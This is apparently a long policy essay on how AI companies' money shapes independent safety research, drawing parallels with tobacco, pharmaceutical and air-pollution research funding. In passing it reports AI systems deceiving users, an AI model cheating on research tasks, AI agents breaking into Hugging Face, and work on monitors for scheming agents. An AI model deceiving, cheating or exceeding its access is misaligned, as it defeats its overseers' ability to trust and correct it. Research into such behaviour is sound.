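Gitcoin tried to avoid the problem by using data it already had. It looked for public records of the events donors had attended and the organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people by the exact set of projects they had supported. The designers dropped this method because conspirators could each give a small sum to a different set of other projects and so appear to have nothing in common.

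Gitcoin eventually used the projects themselves as the groups. A donor belongs to the group of every project they supported, with a weight equal to that project's share of their giving. All of project A's donors therefore belong to A's own group, so when the published algorithm compares that group with another, there is never money for A on both sides. A gift to A attracts matching money only through the *other* projects A's donors support, and a donor who gives only to A attracts none.

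That would exclude many people, since the median donor in Gitcoin's 21st round supported only one project. The version Gitcoin used seems to have been less strict, because it also considered indirect links between donors. Giveth's reply in *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* says only that such gifts have "a significantly dampened impact". In the two-project example, the published version would pay nothing to either project, because nobody supported both.

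The five firms could change that fairly cheaply. If each gave another $250,000 to a different harmless project, A's raw subsidy would rise to $4 million while B's stayed at zero, and A would receive the entire $10 million. B's thousand donors could counter this by spreading their own gifts across projects, but they would need to understand the algorithm first.

A regulator that draws up the groups itself also has to decide when to do it. If it waits until the gifts have arrived, its staff can see which project each possible list of groups would favour. If it publishes the list beforehand, the firms can work out how best to give under it.

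## Capture of the fund's rules, and the money AI firms already give

The staff who draw up groups for CO-QF can decide whether project A gets 82% of the pool or nothing. They also have the simpler power of choosing which projects are listed. If they remove project B, which tests the firms' released models for deception, A gets the whole pool. One official could take away all of B's matching money this way by editing a web page, while the five firms needed 100 entities under false identities to take most of it.

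### What counts as capture

A fund is captured when it repeatedly favors the firms over the public because it needs something from them, such as money, access to models or goodwill. One decision that suits a firm isn't enough, since an honest fund will sometimes agree with the firms. Some scholars use the word "capture" only where the industry set out to get this result, but intent is hard to prove, and the public loses just as much without it.

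Suppose the staff remove B after a meeting with one of the firms. If the firm had promised an official a well-paid job in return, that would be bribery, a private reward for a particular decision. A prosecutor could bring charges, and the regulator could replace the official. But replacing people doesn't end capture, because their successors will need the same things from the same firms.

The firm's engineer might instead have shown that B's test can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If that convinced the staff, it was honest persuasion, even though the firm gained from the result. A good check is whether the argument would have been as convincing from a university that had nothing the fund needed.

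Perhaps nobody on the staff could follow the engineer's argument, and everyone who could works for one of the five firms. The fund then depends on the firms' expertise. The engineer may be right, and removing B may have been a good decision, but the staff can't tell. A firm that notices this can choose whose flaws to point out. This dependence makes capture easier, though a fund can depend on experts for years without being captured.

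The staff might also drop B without any meeting, because they worry about the budget. Suppose the firms voluntarily give the pool $2 million each a year, and the staff think $1 million spent on B would do as much good as $2 million spent elsewhere. Funding B would then gain the equivalent of $1 million. If it led one firm to stop giving for five years, the fund would lose $10 million. Staff who only wanted to fund as much useful research as possible would drop B if they thought the chance of that loss was above 10%. If they reasoned this way every year, the fund would be captured even though nobody had threatened them or lied to them.

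### A fund that AI companies already support

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. The donors were the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gives one total for all eight donors, so the companies' share can't be determined from that figure.

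Some of the philanthropists also had ties to the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. Tallinn was funding AI safety research long before Anthropic existed, so the investment doesn't necessarily explain the donation. But a fund that counted only company gifts as industry money would miss these ties.

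The Meridian Institute first ran the fund through Meridian Prime, which an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes as an independent administrator. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, so the Forum, an association of the fund's corporate donors, began managing the fund itself. Rules that depend on one independent body can fail this way even if nobody tries to weaken them.

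### Themes and eligibility

A donor to a matching fund can choose only among the projects on offer, so whoever picks the research themes has already made much of the decision. In the AI Safety Fund's first round, the administrator invited particular researchers to apply. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) that the money would pay for new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of advanced models, including red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

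The second round was open to applicants and had four themes: biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as fake images. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, while Meridian still ran the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum named the winners that December. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 of more than 100 proposals shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each.

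Judging by their titles, at least six of the 11 projects concern biological or cyber threats. The clearest case of alignment research is a project by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems. It aims to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly works against its developers. Projects by the Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto study how to oversee or discipline groups of AI agents. The themes favoured dangers that companies can discuss without much embarrassment, though several of the projects could still embarrass them. SecureBio, for instance, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

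The 2024 announcement also said the fund would support research only on "deployed versions" of advanced general-purpose models. This rule would favour project B, which tests released models, over project A, which tries to make training more predictable and might not qualify at all. A fund set up to protect its donors from criticism of their current products would be unlikely to have this rule.

The rule has innocent reasons, since outsiders can use a deployed model without special permission and other researchers can repeat their work. But it also keeps the fund's researchers away from models that companies are still developing or use only internally. A discovery about an unreleased model could delay its launch, but the rule only allows research after the company has started selling the model. Read literally, the rule also excludes experiments on small models that researchers train to be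 deceptive to study how deception arises. The Forum's later announcements don't repeat the condition.

The Alignment Project also has support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the British government's AI Security Institute set its research agenda. It funded work that the 2024 rule would probably have excluded, including the Stanford project on optimisers. A company that dislikes a research theme has to persuade somebody outside the industry. Government control still doesn't guarantee independence, because the institute also wants good relations with AI companies.

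### Reviewers

A small bias among reviewers can have a large effect when a fund rejects most proposals. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applications. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and reviewers mark down proposals to test company products by half a standard deviation. Each reviewer could honestly regard the lower mark as a close call. If there are few such proposals, their success rate would fall from 7.5% to about 2.6%.

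Most of that selection happened early, since about seven in eight applications failed to reach the shortlist. A check for industry influence therefore needs to cover who draws up the shortlist as well as who sits on the final board. The published results don't contradict OpenAI's statement that its grant didn't influence the selection, but they can't show whether researchers avoided subjects they thought the backers would dislike.

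In a matching fund, reviewers would only approve a list of projects, and the contributors' gifts would determine how the matching money is divided among them. This makes the reviewers' power easier to overlook. If they reject B as "insufficiently developed", the published figures will show a correct QF calculation in which A receives $10 million.

### Access to models

A grant is much less useful to researchers who can't study the model properly. Project B could buy access to released models like any other customer, but the companies' terms of use might forbid some tests, and a company could close the team's account. Research on unreleased models needs the company's help.

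Companies began offering more of that help in autumn 2026 through "embedded evaluators", outside organisations that work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't give everyone the same access because some information about its models is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. This is a fair reason to limit access, but the company still decides who gets it.

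OpenAI chose four assessors that November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible and welcomed the agreements, but concluded that they fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six weeks before the agreements, that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

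Matching can't solve this problem. Even if B's 1,000 donors directed $8.33 million to a test of the companies' models, the companies could still decide how much the team saw. Without refusing outright, they could make the study much less informative by replying slowly, limiting the number of queries or demanding to approve the report.

### Renewal and the threat to stop paying

A donor can't threaten to withhold money it has already given, so its leverage comes from the next gift. The AI Safety Fund plans to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The Forum will therefore decide which projects are narrow enough and which bottlenecks are urgent. A team that wants to track deception in one company's models over several years might struggle to qualify, however important its work.

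Researchers can't count on the Alignment Project for further money. When their grants end, many will have to approach companies or charities whose wealth comes from AI. They may choose their research with those donors in mind, long before anyone reviews a new application.

A donor's threat to leave would matter more to some funds than to others. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project paid for about 12 of its 60 projects, at an average of £450,000 each. The institute could have run a smaller programme without OpenAI, and a minister could have replaced the money at modest cost.

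QF would give the companies a stronger threat. If the regulator accepted gifts only from the five firms and they all refused to give, every project's raw subsidy would be zero and the $10 million public programme would pay out nothing. One firm couldn't do this alone, but a boycott by several might make the regulator reconsider which projects it had put on the list.

### Company money, employees' money and investors' money

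The companies' gifts to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project are tiny compared with what philanthropy could receive from AI shares. That money belongs to different people, some of whom are freer than others to support a critic.

| Source | Who owned the wealth | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Anthropic's donation match | Anthropic | Employees who pledge shares |
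| Founders' and employees' own gifts | The founders and employees | The founders and employees |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, which owns part of OpenAI | The foundation |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly a Facebook co-founder and his wife | Coefficient Giving |

Anthropic set up the first of these in October 2026. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to the fund, worth roughly $70 billion at the company's November listing price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set level. The initial stake alone is several thousand times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

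Independent safety research may not receive much of the money from Anthropic's proposed fund. Anthropic says it does most of its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial as well as public value. The fund might instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic's main example is help for workers affected by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the company hadn't named recipients or set eligibility rules.

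Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which says the board "will determine the allocations and distributions" until it approves a governance structure. The October announcement made the transfer of shares to the fund subject to stockholder approval. The filing, eight days later, says Anthropic had already contributed 846,840,960 shares and doesn't mention a vote. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's shares will go toward lobbying or political donations.

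Ordinary shareholders have limited control over that board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. The trust gives the board some independence from investors, but the directors also run a business that a critical study could harm. The danger is that universities and nonprofits outside the company come to depend on its fund. If the directors declined to fund a critical study, that would not be capture, because the fund belongs to the company.

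Anthropic's donation match gives employees more say. When they pledge shares to charity, the company adds to the pledge, so they direct company money much as New Yorkers directed the city's. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (ABC News, 2026) reports that about half of employees take part. Token Runner found a $541 million expense for the programme in 2025, about 4% of the company's operating costs. That is over 50 times the $10 million pool in the two-project example, though much of it presumably goes to causes other than AI.

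The founders' pledges are larger still. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the 80% of their shares they have promised to give away at $112 billion, based on the listing price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that much of the new money could reach nonprofits close to effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety organisations grew out of.

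Anthropic employees can support research that the company would never fund, because it doesn't have to approve their gifts. But an employee who still holds $5 million of Anthropic shares would lose $50,000 if a study lowered the share price by 1%. Someone who had sold their shares and left the company would have less reason to worry. A donor's current holdings therefore matter more than where their fortune came from.

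The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict on a much larger scale. EconoTimes reports that it held 26% of OpenAI's business after a reorganisation in 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. A study that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, more than 100 times what OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. The foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion covers health and technical solutions for "AI resilience". The second category could include alignment research, but also work such as defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the $25 billion isn't a measure of the foundation's safety grants.

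Investors' money is the hardest to classify. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That money didn't belong to OpenAI, but Coefficient's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices.

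That argument is strongest for future giving. Most of Coefficient's resources had already come from Facebook shares, and a grant Redwood has already received won't shrink if an AI company's value falls. An evaluator that planned its next five years around gifts from Anthropic employees would be much more vulnerable to such a fall.

### The dispute over evaluators

The question of whose money evaluators can accept became more urgent after AI companies promised to let them in. On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says in its *Governance* that it founded and chairs this network. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also says that evaluators should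 have full editorial control and should keep their funding even if their results embarrass the company.

These conditions rule out the most obvious forms of control, but an evaluator could still accept a large unconditional gift from a company's founder or employee, or a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The letter does ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Apollo and SecureBio both received grants from the fund in 2025. Apollo is now assessing OpenAI, and SecureBio is working with Anthropic, so two of the fund's 11 second-round grantees evaluate companies that donated to it.

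Under Anthropic's similar standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to sell Anthropic's AI to large businesses. It's hard to see how this partnership differs from the significant commercial business that the Forum's letter warns against.

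In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the problem is much wider: billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, which writes safety standards for AI companies, previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity in the same network. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement between oil companies and environmental assessors.

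Bak-Coleman's argument uses a test from METR's own conflict policy. Staff must write down any potential conflicts among the people working on an assessment and consider whether an outsider who read the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote the test for conflicts among staff, and Bak-Coleman also applies it to the network of funders. That seems reasonable, because a reader could worry about either. But the test is about trust, so an evaluator can fail it without having changed any results.

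Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist in AEF-1, the Evaluator Forum's detailed standard, has a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but none about whether they recently left or are discussing a job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the checklist's question was still "No".

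The example counts against the checklist more than against METR, since Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures. Influence over an evaluator can also bias a report against a company. OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before and could gain from a harsh report on its rival. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement.

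Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, or with donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first objection is especially relevant to a matching fund, because a team that accepts no money from a company might still soften a report so that it can study the next model.

Supporters of the evaluators can reply that the evaluators have published findings unfavorable to AI companies. In May 2025, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of the model, which Apollo had found to deceive people at high rates. Seven months later, Apollo won its grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helps fund. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, and OpenAI still chose METR as an assessor in 2026.

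People in this network also criticise companies in public. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, worked on safety at OpenAI. Adler told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Someone who feared losing Anthropic's goodwill would probably have criticised the company less harshly.

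These cases are good evidence that the companies don't control what evaluators publish, but weaker evidence that they have no influence over what evaluators study. Apollo's warning concerned an early version of a model, and Anthropic could report it alongside changes made before release. Nobody can list the studies that evaluators decided not to propose because they needed access or money. Bak-Coleman hasn't shown that funding changed any finding, but the evaluators' defenders can't settle the matter by citing the critical reports that did appear.

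The White House's plan doesn't settle it either, because the six companies that made commitments in December 2026 will hire and pay their own outside auditors. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, had already questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would provide meaningful oversight. A company that can replace its auditor has the same leverage as a donor that can decline to renew a grant.

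Better evidence would come from comparing how evaluators with and without ties to AI companies test the same models, including which tests they choose. There are too few such evaluations for a convincing comparison. Tobacco and drug research have much longer records, with enough studies to compare industry-funded ones with others.

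## What industry-directed research funding did in other fields

A company that pays for research can bias the results, as when a drug maker's trial makes its product look better than it is. It can also influence which questions get studied, as when nobody gets money to compare the drug with a cheaper one.

A matching fund is more likely to bias which questions get studied than what the studies conclude, because its contributors help decide which projects get money but don't collect the data or write the conclusions. Readers can also partly correct for biased conclusions. If AI companies paid for tests of whether their models deceive users, a sceptical reader could discount the results, but would have nothing to assess if the tests were never run.

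### Biased answers in drug trials

The best evidence on whether funding affects what studies find comes from medicine, because most clinical trial reports list their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

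Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17–1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19–1.51). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

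The flaws in method that reviewers usually look for don't explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or reported all their outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies.

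Cochrane attributes the gap to industry bias, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and some of the apparent bias in the results comes from how companies choose what to test. A company that has worked on a drug for years may pay for the trials it expects to succeed. It can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial were flawless, doctors still wouldn't know whether a rival's drug worked better.

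Newer figures suggest a second funder might help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because public bodies may join trials whose outcome is less certain, and successful trials probably attract more citations.

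An AI company could choose an easy benchmark much as a drug company chooses an easy comparison. The ratio of 1.27 doesn't transfer to a matching fund, though. A drug company often designs the trial and holds the data, which a contributor to a matching fund would not normally do. But drug regulators require trials before a product goes on sale and expect companies to register their methods in advance. AI research has few such rules, so a sponsor that did get involved in a study would face fewer constraints.

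### Biased questions

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles about corporate influence on research agendas (University of Sydney, 2018). Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries had reshaped whole fields around topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten reported surveys and interviews, in which researchers generally knew that a sponsor could affect their choice of subject.

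Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* gives examples from the review: medical companies fund research on drugs and devices with high potential income, while food companies tend to study single nutrients rather than whole diets. A manufacturer can advertise a nutrient it adds to a product, but has little to gain from advice to cook more vegetables.

In a separate study of projects sponsored by the food industry, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% looked at lack of exercise and only 10% at highly processed food. This suggests that the funding may have influenced what was studied, but we can't tell how much without knowing how independent researchers divided their time.

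Some researchers doubt that the effect is large. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a 2021 analysis of the biomedical research agenda, notes that earlier studies disagree on whether business ties have skewed university research. Most of those studies relied on case studies or asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced them. The same problem affects *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' opinions. One complained that industry money "fails to address many key research and policy questions", which may well be true but is an opinion rather than a measurement.

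The pattern can appear quickly in a new field. Canada legalised cannabis for general use in October 2018. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, two Canadian universities announced research chairs funded by cannabis companies the following month. The topics included possible medical uses, the genetics of growing the plant in a cold climate and laboratory methods for making its active compounds. These are all respectable subjects, and a cannabis company could profit from research on any of them.

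An industry can also steer public research without paying for it. In 1971, the US National Institute of Dental Research launched a programme to eliminate tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of internal documents, found that the institute's first call for proposals incorporated 78% of a report from the sugar industry. The programme looked for ways to limit the damage sugar does to teeth, such as a vaccine against decay, and its initial priorities left out research that might have harmed sugar sales.

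During the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less harmful cigarette, because the companies understood the product better than its own staff did and would have to put any results into practice. A regulator might invite AI companies to direct a matching fund for the same reasons.

### The tobacco companies' research council

In January 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco organisations set up a joint research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* attributes the strategy to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations company. Hill persuaded the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that research could help sustain doubt.

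The companies didn't formally choose the grants. The council's last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described how they were selected in written testimony for the tobacco companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. A board of outside scientists, none of whom had worked for a tobacco company, discussed each application and scored it by secret ballot. The scientific director then funded the best-scoring projects, with a few exceptions to balance the fields. Representatives of the companies approved the annual budget.

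By 1999, the council had awarded 1,335 grants and spent about $317 million on research. The work led to at least 6,400 publications, many in leading journals, and in 1998 a third of the board's members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. These facts come from McAllister, who was a paid consultant to the defunct council and so not a neutral source, but opponents could check them.

In a survey of scientists who held the council's grants in 1989, more than 90% of those who replied said that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. The council evidently didn't need its researchers to think otherwise. Much of its money went to basic biology, such as how cancer develops, and the companies could meanwhile tell the public that scientists were still investigating.

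McAllister testified that the council, which existed to study smoking and health, could not fund research on how to design cigarettes or on whether some brands were more harmful than others. Staff told the few people who asked about such projects that applying would be pointless. McAllister understood that the restriction came from competition law, which is plausible, given the government's 1969 case against the carmakers.

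AI companies could make the same argument about Project B, because testing five rivals' models amounts to comparing brands. If the companies ran a fund jointly, they could leave B off its list on legal advice, and the fund's reviewers could still judge every remaining proposal honestly.

The council's lawyers also had a larger role than the public knew. In 1978, its directors authorised lawyers to check that projects fell within the council's legal powers. McAllister says that for several years afterwards, a lawyer who apparently also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some grant applications.

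From 1966 to 1990, the council also administered "Special Projects", which McAllister's totals leave out. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects and the companies approved them. Judge Kessler (2006) accepted much of this in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, discussing the Special Projects under the heading of joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers". According to an internal document reproduced in Frontline's *Science to Order*, one project had a budget of $855,000 to measure people's exposure to airborne tobacco smoke. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company to show that lawyers helped select outside research, in sharp contrast to the industry's public statements.

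Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that they "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents". By then the council no longer existed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that a 1998 settlement with American states had required the companies to dissolve it and two related bodies, and that Kessler's ruling barred them from recreating any of the three.

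Equating AI companies with tobacco companies would be unfair. Cigarettes killed many of their regular users, and research was unlikely to make them safe. AI developers, by contrast, have commercial reasons to want much alignment research to succeed. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 rule limiting research to deployed models was also nearly the opposite of the council's ban on comparing brands.

Distinguished reviewers, secret ballots and papers in top journals all suggested that the council was independent. Outsiders could read its annual reports from 1956 onwards, but they learned about the lawyers' involvement mainly from leaks and lawsuits. *The 'snowball effect'*, a 2021 study of alcohol research funding, mentions that litigation against tobacco companies eventually released more than 70 million pages of internal documents. Nobody has anything comparable for AI companies, so a clean public record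 is only modest evidence that the companies don't influence the choice of research.

### A foundation with one donor

In 2017, the cigarette company Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would have its own board and award research grants. *Heated tobacco products* describes the plan as an apparent attempt to repair the company's reputation and expand the market for devices that heat tobacco instead of burning it.

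The foundation was legally separate from Philip Morris International but had no other source of money. According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage, its governing documents made the funding depend on work towards its stated goals, which matched the company's own. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. The company didn't need to approve individual grants to influence research if the foundation's purpose already directed researchers towards the subjects the company preferred.

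*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a list of methods that industries have used to influence science. It found marked similarities, including the production of research that suited the tobacco industry. The comparison depends on judgement, since funding research on less harmful products could be either a public service or marketing. The University of Bath group behind the study has received money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, a major funder of anti-smoking campaigns.

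Many researchers refused to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it either. *Public health round-up* reports that in 2019 the head of the World Health Organization rejected a proposal to cooperate and urged governments to do the same. Such a boycott protects the researchers' reputations, but it may make the funder's choices worse, because the people most likely to ask awkward questions don't apply. The foundation accepted a final payment from the company in 2023 and later changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

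An AI safety fund probably wouldn't face such a boycott, because many respected alignment researchers already accept company money or have worked for the companies. But it could easily have the same weakness in its founding documents. A company might hand all control over grants to a fund whose purpose was "to help society benefit from advanced AI". Trustees who took those words seriously could reasonably decide that a study arguing against releasing a model was outside their remit. If the fund had several donors and one objected, the trustees could at least turn to the others, although five AI companies might all prefer the same wording.

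### When government and carmakers paid together

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the harm from air pollution, is good evidence that industry money can support research whose findings cost the industry a lot of money. It began in 1980, when carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each had reason to distrust research the other controlled. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its first board.

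The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* says the institute typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the motor vehicle industry, and lists 24 vehicle and engine companies. If those companies split half of the budget equally, each would supply about 2% of the total, so the institute could withstand the loss of any one of them. Under the same arrangement, five AI companies would each supply 10%.

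Sponsors can influence the institute's general direction but not its grants. A description of an EPA grant on HigherGov, a website about government contracts, explains the procedure. The institute consults the EPA, industry sponsors and others about research needs when it draws up its strategic plan. A research committee then invites competing proposals, selects the studies and oversees them. When a study is finished, a separate review committee that had no part in selecting it examines the report and publishes a commentary, so the researchers can't withhold an unwelcome result.

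The institute's best-known test came from the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993. Researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities with different levels of air pollution. *Particulate Matter Air Pollution* reports that, after adjustment for smoking, weight and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 1.08–1.47). A larger study with data from the American Cancer Society also linked fine particles to early death.

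The EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups expected the limits to cost billions of dollars a year and demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute instead gave the data to a team under Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa that had played no part in either study.

Krewski's team first checked the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and got nearly the same results. It then tested whether the association between pollution and deaths persisted under different statistical models and after accounting for other possible explanations. For the American Cancer Society data, these included local income, poverty, unemployment and education. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* says that none of these factors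 explained the association. The institute also published some complications the team found, notably that the association was stronger among people with less education.

The reanalysis appeared in 2000 and made the studies much harder to dismiss, partly because carmakers had helped pay for the institute. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) added data from 11 more years, when the air in the six cities was cleaner, and still found an association between fine particles and mortality.

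The reanalysis is less conclusive evidence about whether industry funding biases the choice of research questions. Harvard researchers had already chosen the question and published an answer, so the institute only had to decide whether the answer was right. It might have behaved differently if someone had asked it to fund the original Six Cities study.

The Health Effects Institute's recent choice of projects suggests that it does not avoid studies that could embarrass its sponsors, which include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the American Petroleum Institute. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes one study which found that national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. Another study identified oil and gas operations as the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico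 and Colorado. However, nobody knows which studies the institute decided not to invite.

AI safety research could copy much of this. A government could supply half the money, and separate committees could choose and review the work. But a team that wants to study an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission, while air pollution researchers can put a monitor beside a road without a carmaker's permission. The institute also benefited from decades of agreement about how to measure pollution and count deaths. Alignment researchers still argue over what counts as deception in a model, so a reanalysis might not settle a dispute as clearly.

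Public funding doesn't guarantee that regulators will use the results either. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA dropped its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Research on how many deaths a limit would prevent is less useful to a regulator that no longer counts the value of preventing them. A fund that depends on one government for half its budget is also at risk if that government loses interest.

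### Levies that producers direct

Farmers in many countries pay a compulsory levy for research and advertising. In the United States, the levy on eggs goes to the American Egg Board, which operates under a 1974 law. Egg producers' organisations nominate its members, and the secretary of agriculture appoints them and oversees the budget. Producers have to pay, but the industry still largely chooses the research.

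Industry funding may have affected how researchers described their findings on eggs and cholesterol. In a 2019 review, Barnard and colleagues found that no studies from the 1950s had industry funding, compared with about 60% of those from the 2010s. Most of the studies found that eggs raised cholesterol, regardless of who funded them. But about half of the industry-funded trials had conclusions that played this down, compared with roughly one in eight of the others. Not all of the industry money came from the compulsory levy, and the reviewers worked with a group that promotes vegan diets. Even so, Cochrane found a similar mismatch between results and conclusions in drug trials, and making the levy compulsory doesn't seem to have prevented the mismatch in egg research.

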